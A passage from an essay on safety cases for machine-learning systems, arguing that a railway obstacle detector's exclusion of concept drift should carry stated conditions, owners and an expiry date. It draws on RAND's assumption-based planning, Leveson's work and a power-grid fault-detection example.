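The exclusion that Zeller and Schnitzer wrote has no end date, so on paper it will still hold in 2055, even if the operator has rewritten its rules by then. To avoid this, a developer can use the safety case to rule out concept drift at approval as an assumption with stated conditions, make someone responsible for monitoring those conditions, and set a date when the assumption expires unless someone renews it. This doesn't require collecting fresh labels from the first day of service.

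The parts of this third position come from military planning, accident prevention and research on safety cases.

### Planning for an assumption to fail

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to thirty years ahead, about the life of a train. The Cold War had just ended, and planning for only the most likely future had become risky. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) recommends starting from the assumptions behind an existing plan. An assumption is important if the planners would have to change the plan significantly without it, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the planning period.

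For each vulnerable assumption, the planners define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. They also define shaping actions, which are usually meant to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails.

For example, the oil company Shell was considering an expensive platform for a gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of the oil and gas market. Shell's planners worked out what would have to happen in Moscow before that limit could be removed, and identified people who might bring it about, including Mikhail Gorbachev. They needed to know what his coming to power would mean for the price of gas, but they didn't have to predict that it would happen.

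Good signposts are hard to find. The Army assumed in its plans that it would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability. Dewar and his colleagues doubted that even seven United Nations interventions in a row would clearly show that this role had passed to someone else. For the train, "more people are riding unusual vehicles" is unclear in the same way. A new rule about fallen branches is a much better signpost because it is written down and dated.

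Dewar and colleagues also point out that planners are often the wrong people to watch a signpost. Army staff who write doctrine rely on assumptions about foreign weapons that intelligence staff are better placed to check. The railway has the same problem because the manufacturer makes the assumption, but the operator writes the rules about obstacles and a separate infrastructure company may put up the marker posts.

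RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's book of the same name, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. The book concentrates on assumptions that are both vulnerable and "load-bearing". The exclusion of concept drift is load-bearing because every old label and test result depends on the right answers staying the same.

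The engineer Nancy Leveson applied a similar idea to accident prevention. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), she writes that decades of searching for warning signs that work across whole industries, such as maintenance backlogs, have produced little progress. She proposes deriving the warning signs from the assumptions behind each system instead.

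She is sceptical of excluding something because it seems unlikely. Engineers had assumed that the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries would have one event in ten million flight hours, but there were two in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. She also observes that what developers dismiss as too unlikely, as concept drift was here, will often get low priority in operation.

A presentation published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) draws on Leveson's work to distinguish between assumptions that were wrong from the start and those that became wrong over time. A review of the exclusion should look for both. For example, if annotators left small branches unmarked in 2023 although the rules already required trains to stop for them, the detector has handled branches incorrectly since approval, even though nothing has changed.

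### Safety cases that expect to be updated

Traditional safety cases make it awkward to withdraw an assumption. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the usual view, in which engineers build the argument to get a system approved and shouldn't need to update it often. On this view, an argument that has to change after the system has been in operation was invalid to begin with. An engineer who reports a failed assumption is then also reporting that the approval was a mistake, and so has a good reason not to report it.

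Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed an alternative in their 2015 paper *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, which uses an aviation example to describe safety cases that engineers maintain throughout a system's life. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* describes the aim as re-evaluating, while the system is running, whether the safety assumptions made during design are still valid. It also splits the safety case into connected modules, which should make it easier to see how far the effects of a failed assumption spread.

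Engineers can also write down in advance the reasons that would make them give up a claim, which are called defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes defeaters, and rebuttals to them, in its template for the claim that a system's requirements are well defined. For the exclusion, one defeater is "the operator has changed the rule about branches". A possible rebuttal is that the detector reports branches anyway and other software decides whether to brake.

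Cheng, Doan and colleagues at Siemens and Fraunhofer proposed a way to automate part of this in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022). They attach tags to the parts of a safety case and express each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula. When something changes, an engineer can query the safety case to find which evidence is no longer valid. Their example is a factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking. On the train, a tag such as "definition of obstacle" could link the rulebook to the labelling guide, the test labels and the measured PFD. A new rule about branches would then flag all of them.

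This would work only if somebody had attached the tags, and the published exclusion gives only a reason and an example, with no evidence to tag. The methods are also unfinished. Denney and colleagues called their extension of safety cases to changes in operation "ongoing work" in 2023. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that evidence from deployment should be able to strengthen, challenge or invalidate claims, but describes principled rules for this as still to be developed. A table is enough for a single assumption with four premises.

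### The train's exclusion, rewritten

One possible wording is:

> For this version of the detector, with the sensors fitted at approval and on the lines listed in the ODD, we assume that the correct answer for a given sensor reading will not change. This assumption depends on the four conditions in the table, which the operator's safety manager is responsible for monitoring. It lapses if any condition fails, or three years after approval unless an independent assessor has agreed to renew it.

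The conditions are the four premises from the reconstructed argument. The figures and intervals are suggestions.

| Condition | Evidence at approval | What would defeat it | Who would see it | Review | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles keep their appearance | Recall for each group, such as adults, children, wheelchair users and cars | A new group large enough to push the PFD over 1% | Track workers and drivers on the same line | Every year | Stage tests with the new group and run more slowly if the detector fails them |
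| The definition of an obstacle stays fixed | A written labelling guide that matches the rulebook | Any change to what trains must stop for | The staff who edit the rulebook | Before a new rule takes effect | Test the detector under the new rule and run more slowly until it passes |
| The sensor data settle the answer | The share of objects that annotators can identify at braking distance | A new camera, a higher speed limit or new look-alikes beside the line | The workshop, timetable planners and infrastructure company | Before each such change, and every year | Keep the old camera or speed until tests succeed, or run more slowly |
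| Something else handles all other changes | A data drift monitor tested on this train | The monitor fails a test, or its alarms go unanswered for a month | The control centre | Every month | Put a driver back on board until the monitor works |

The safe.trAIn project had no monitor to list in the last row, so in 2025 an assessor would have had to refuse the exclusion in this form. A reader of the one-sentence version can't tell that the monitor is missing, because the wording "not relevant" would be the same if there were one.

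The first row has the weakest signpost. A new group that the detector finds 80% of the time would break the target once it made up about 1.4% of encounters, as calculated earlier, but nobody can measure a share that small when trains meet so few obstacles. The operator should therefore test a new kind of object once track workers see it regularly, even if trains have hardly met any.

To decide which actions the Army had to take early, Dewar and his colleagues asked how soon an assumption might fail, how well they could foresee the failure, and how long the response would take. Asking the same questions about each condition suggests that different conditions need different reviews. A new rule about branches could arrive at any time, and updating the detector may take years because it has to be re-assessed. But the operator writes the rule, so the operator can know about the change long before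 it takes effect.

The difference this makes is easy to estimate. Take the fleet of 100 trains with one dangerous encounter per train a year, and the earlier assumption of 50 branches for every 1,000 other obstacles. The trains meet five branches a year and the detector misses all of them. If the rule changes at a random time and the operator finds out only at the next scheduled review, the average delay is half the interval between reviews:

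| When the operator checks the rules | Average delay | Branches missed before anyone notices |
|---|---|---|
| Every five years | 2.5 years | 12–13 |
| Every year | 6 months | 2–3 |
| Before each new rule takes effect | None | 0 |

Checking the exclusion when a change occurs is safer and takes less work than reviewing it frequently. A review date is still useful as a backstop for changes that nobody has reported.

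Some preparation is worthwhile even if no condition ever fails. The developers can have annotators mark every branch in the training images as "branch", including the small ones that trains may run over today. This would be a hedging action in RAND's terms. It takes a little more labelling now and may save the developers from going through all the old recordings again if the rule changes. The operator can also buy spare cameras of the original type, which is a shaping action because it keeps the condition about the sensors true for longer.

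### Where railway procedures could hold the conditions

Railways already have a procedure for this. EN 50129 has safety-related application conditions, which are rules that the people who install, operate or maintain a system must follow for its safety case to hold. Manufacturers use them to pass on responsibility for things they can't control. For the detector, the manufacturer could require the operator to report any planned change in the rules about obstacles, and the workshop not to fit a different camera without a test. A condition about look-alikes would have to reach the infrastructure company, which didn't buy the detector and may not know about it.

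Good application conditions specify what somebody has to do. For example, a supervisor can put "Report each new kind of vehicle that track workers see on the line" into a work instruction, and an auditor can check it. "Obstacles shall not change significantly" would be useless because no operator can follow it.

The other procedure is the European safety method for railway changes, Regulation (EU) 402/2013. It covers operational and organisational changes as well as technical ones, so it can apply to a new rule about branches even if the train is unchanged. The company proposing a change first considers whether it affects safety. If it does, the company uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant. Among other things, it must consider how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether it can monitor and reverse the change. It must also take into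 account earlier safety-related changes that were too small to count as significant, which helps when several modest changes together use up the detector's margin.

A significant change leads to a full risk assessment with an independent assessment body. Walter and Hegemann describe how Deutsche Bahn follows this process for the robot that inspects its trains. The company defines the system, has a team with wide-ranging expertise look for foreseeable hazards, and enters them in a hazard log. For each hazard whose risk isn't broadly acceptable, it chooses how to judge the risk and derives safety requirements. If a safety measure proves inadequate, the company must reassess the risk. Such a hazard log could easily include the conditions for excluding concept drift.

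The log entry matters because the person who changes the rule may not realise that it affects the detector, since requiring trains to stop for more branches looks as if it can only make the railway safer. If the hazard log lists "definition of obstacle" as an assumption of the detector's safety case, somebody at least has a reason to call the manufacturer.

The procedure starts only when a company proposes a change, so it also doesn't cover changes that nobody proposes, such as the arrival of e-scooters or a new habit of wearing headphones near the tracks. The expiry date can close part of this gap if the operator treats renewing the exclusion as a change that somebody has to propose and justify. The exclusion then ends if everyone forgets about it, whereas the published version would continue.

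### The same test for a power grid

The power-grid system in *AI Hazard Management* is a useful second case because its target is a physical event. Schnitzer and colleagues want to detect high-impedance ground faults, in which current leaks from a power line to the ground through a poor conductor. Such faults can start wildfires, and even experts find them hard to identify. When the neural network detects one in the voltage and current readings, it alerts a human user, who decides what to do.

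The case study is a simulated application of the framework to four hazards, based on four hours of interviews with the system's lead data scientist and domain expert. Schnitzer and his colleagues judged data drift relevant and suggested comparing current data with the training data at regular intervals. Concept drift is on their general list but isn't one of the four, so they neither excluded it nor explained how to handle it.

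A power grid's readings depend on its equipment as well as on the laws of physics. An engineer who excluded concept drift because the laws of physics won't change during the grid's life, an argument much like the one about evolution, would overlook changes in the equipment. The case study doesn't measure the effect of such changes, so the following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a wire at 11,500 volts touches dry ground, and the path to earth has a resistance of 10,000 ohms. By Ohm's law, the fault current is

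I = 11,500 / 10,000 = 1.15 A

which is tiny compared with the current that the line normally carries. Now suppose the utility changes how the grid is earthed, to limit fault currents, and this has the same effect as another 10,000 ohms in the path. The same wire on the same ground now produces 0.58 A. The fault obeys the same law as before, but P(X|Y) has changed, and a frozen network that learned to look for currents around 1.15 A may miss it. If 0.58 A used to be a reading that hardly ever came from a fault and now often does, P(Y|X) has changed as well. The effect resembles that of the new thermal camera on the train.

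New equipment can also produce signals that resemble a fault. Suppose that one in a thousand recordings contains a fault, that 30% of faults produce an irregular pattern, and that one in 10,000 recordings without a fault shows it too. A recording with the pattern then has a 75% chance of containing a fault. If new solar inverters and car chargers make the pattern ten times as common in recordings without a fault, that chance drops to 23%. The network will still find as many faults as before, but most of the alarms for this pattern will be false, and the user may start to ignore them.

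Put through the same test as the train, the grid's exclusion would look like this:

- **Appearance** is the weakest condition. Faults keep their physics, but their electrical signature depends on equipment that the utility replaces and extends.
- **Definition** is more stable than on the train, because a wire either leaks current to the ground or doesn't. The utility could still change which leaks it considers dangerous, for example after a wildfire.
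- **Sensor data** are often ambiguous, since even experts struggle to recognise these faults from the readings.
- **Other changes** would need the regular comparison that Schnitzer and colleagues suggest. It might notice the new earthing or the inverters because the readings change, but it couldn't tell which readings now mean a fault.

The utility has some advantages over the railway, however. It knows when it changes the earthing, and it often has to approve large new installations. It could also stage faults by connecting a line to the ground through a resistor, and each alarm that a crew investigates provides a fresh label. (Missed faults don't, unless something burns.)

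A defensible exclusion would cover one section of the grid with its present equipment, and lapse when the utility changes the earthing or connects a large amount of new electronics. If such changes happen every few months, the utility would do better to treat concept drift as relevant and stage faults on a schedule.

### Is this just monitoring under another name?

These conditions bring back some of the monitoring that people hoped to avoid by ruling out concept drift, but most of it takes little effort. Noticing a doubled PFD from its effects could take about eight years, whereas the conditions concern its causes. Someone reviews rulebook changes before they take effect and notices when the workshop orders a different camera, and neither task requires a labelled image. The annual follow-up of distant smudges needs some labels, but dozens rather than thousands.

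Those who presume change have the opposite complaint, that a table of conditions contains only the failures somebody thought of, while monitoring is meant to catch the others. This is harder to answer. The safety manager can add a rule that suspends the exclusion whenever the detector misses an obstacle and the investigation can't trace the miss to a known weakness. The suspension lasts until someone finds the cause. But this rule works only if someone reports the miss. The rewritten exclusion is safer than the published one, but relying on it can still miss failures that regularly labelling new data might reveal.

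Choosing the right people to fill in the table can reduce this problem. In Dewar and his colleagues' experience, finding an organisation's assumptions requires people who know it well, but outsiders are almost better at imagining what might change. They also warn planners not to guess what will happen when the task is to list what could. For the train, a wheelchair user or someone who designs delivery robots might add more to the table than another expert on neural networks.

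### Will the reviews become a formality?

The more serious worry is that nobody will act on a problem after it is detected. Leveson describes the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history. An audit two years earlier had recorded most of the practices that led directly to the accident, but nobody fixed them. When the plant switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical at a safe temperature, staff raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match. She concludes that detecting a problem isn't enough without a management process for acting on it.

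A railway could treat its conditions the same way. The data drift monitor raises too many alarms, so someone relaxes its threshold. At the annual review, the safety manager copies last year's text because nothing seems to have happened.

There are psychological reasons to expect this too. People pay more attention to evidence that supports their view, and they may conclude that something is impossible because they can't think of how it would happen. Leveson also says that people find it harder to imagine slow, cumulative changes than sudden ones. A reviewer who sees the same tracks every day will find it hard to notice that they have changed over fifteen years.

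Habli, Alexander and Hawkins explain in *Safety Cases* that new systems in sectors such as defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before they can be approved, particularly in Britain. A train manufacturer therefore has strong reason to take the safety case seriously until the train enters service, and much less reason afterwards.

The automatic expiry helps because somebody has to act to keep the exclusion, and the assessor can demand new evidence before agreeing. For example, the assessor could choose an object that has become common since the last review and ask the operator to test the system with one on a track. The result of that test would be much harder to copy from last year's report than a statement about human evolution. Schnitzer and colleagues require expert approval to exclude adversarial attacks but set no date for renewing it.

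The response to a lapsed exclusion also needs thought. If a failed condition would take 100 trains out of service overnight, the people involved will find reasons to believe that it hasn't failed. Most of the actions in the table are therefore speed restrictions and tests, because a safety manager is more likely to report a failed condition if the trains will arrive ten minutes late than if they won't run at all.
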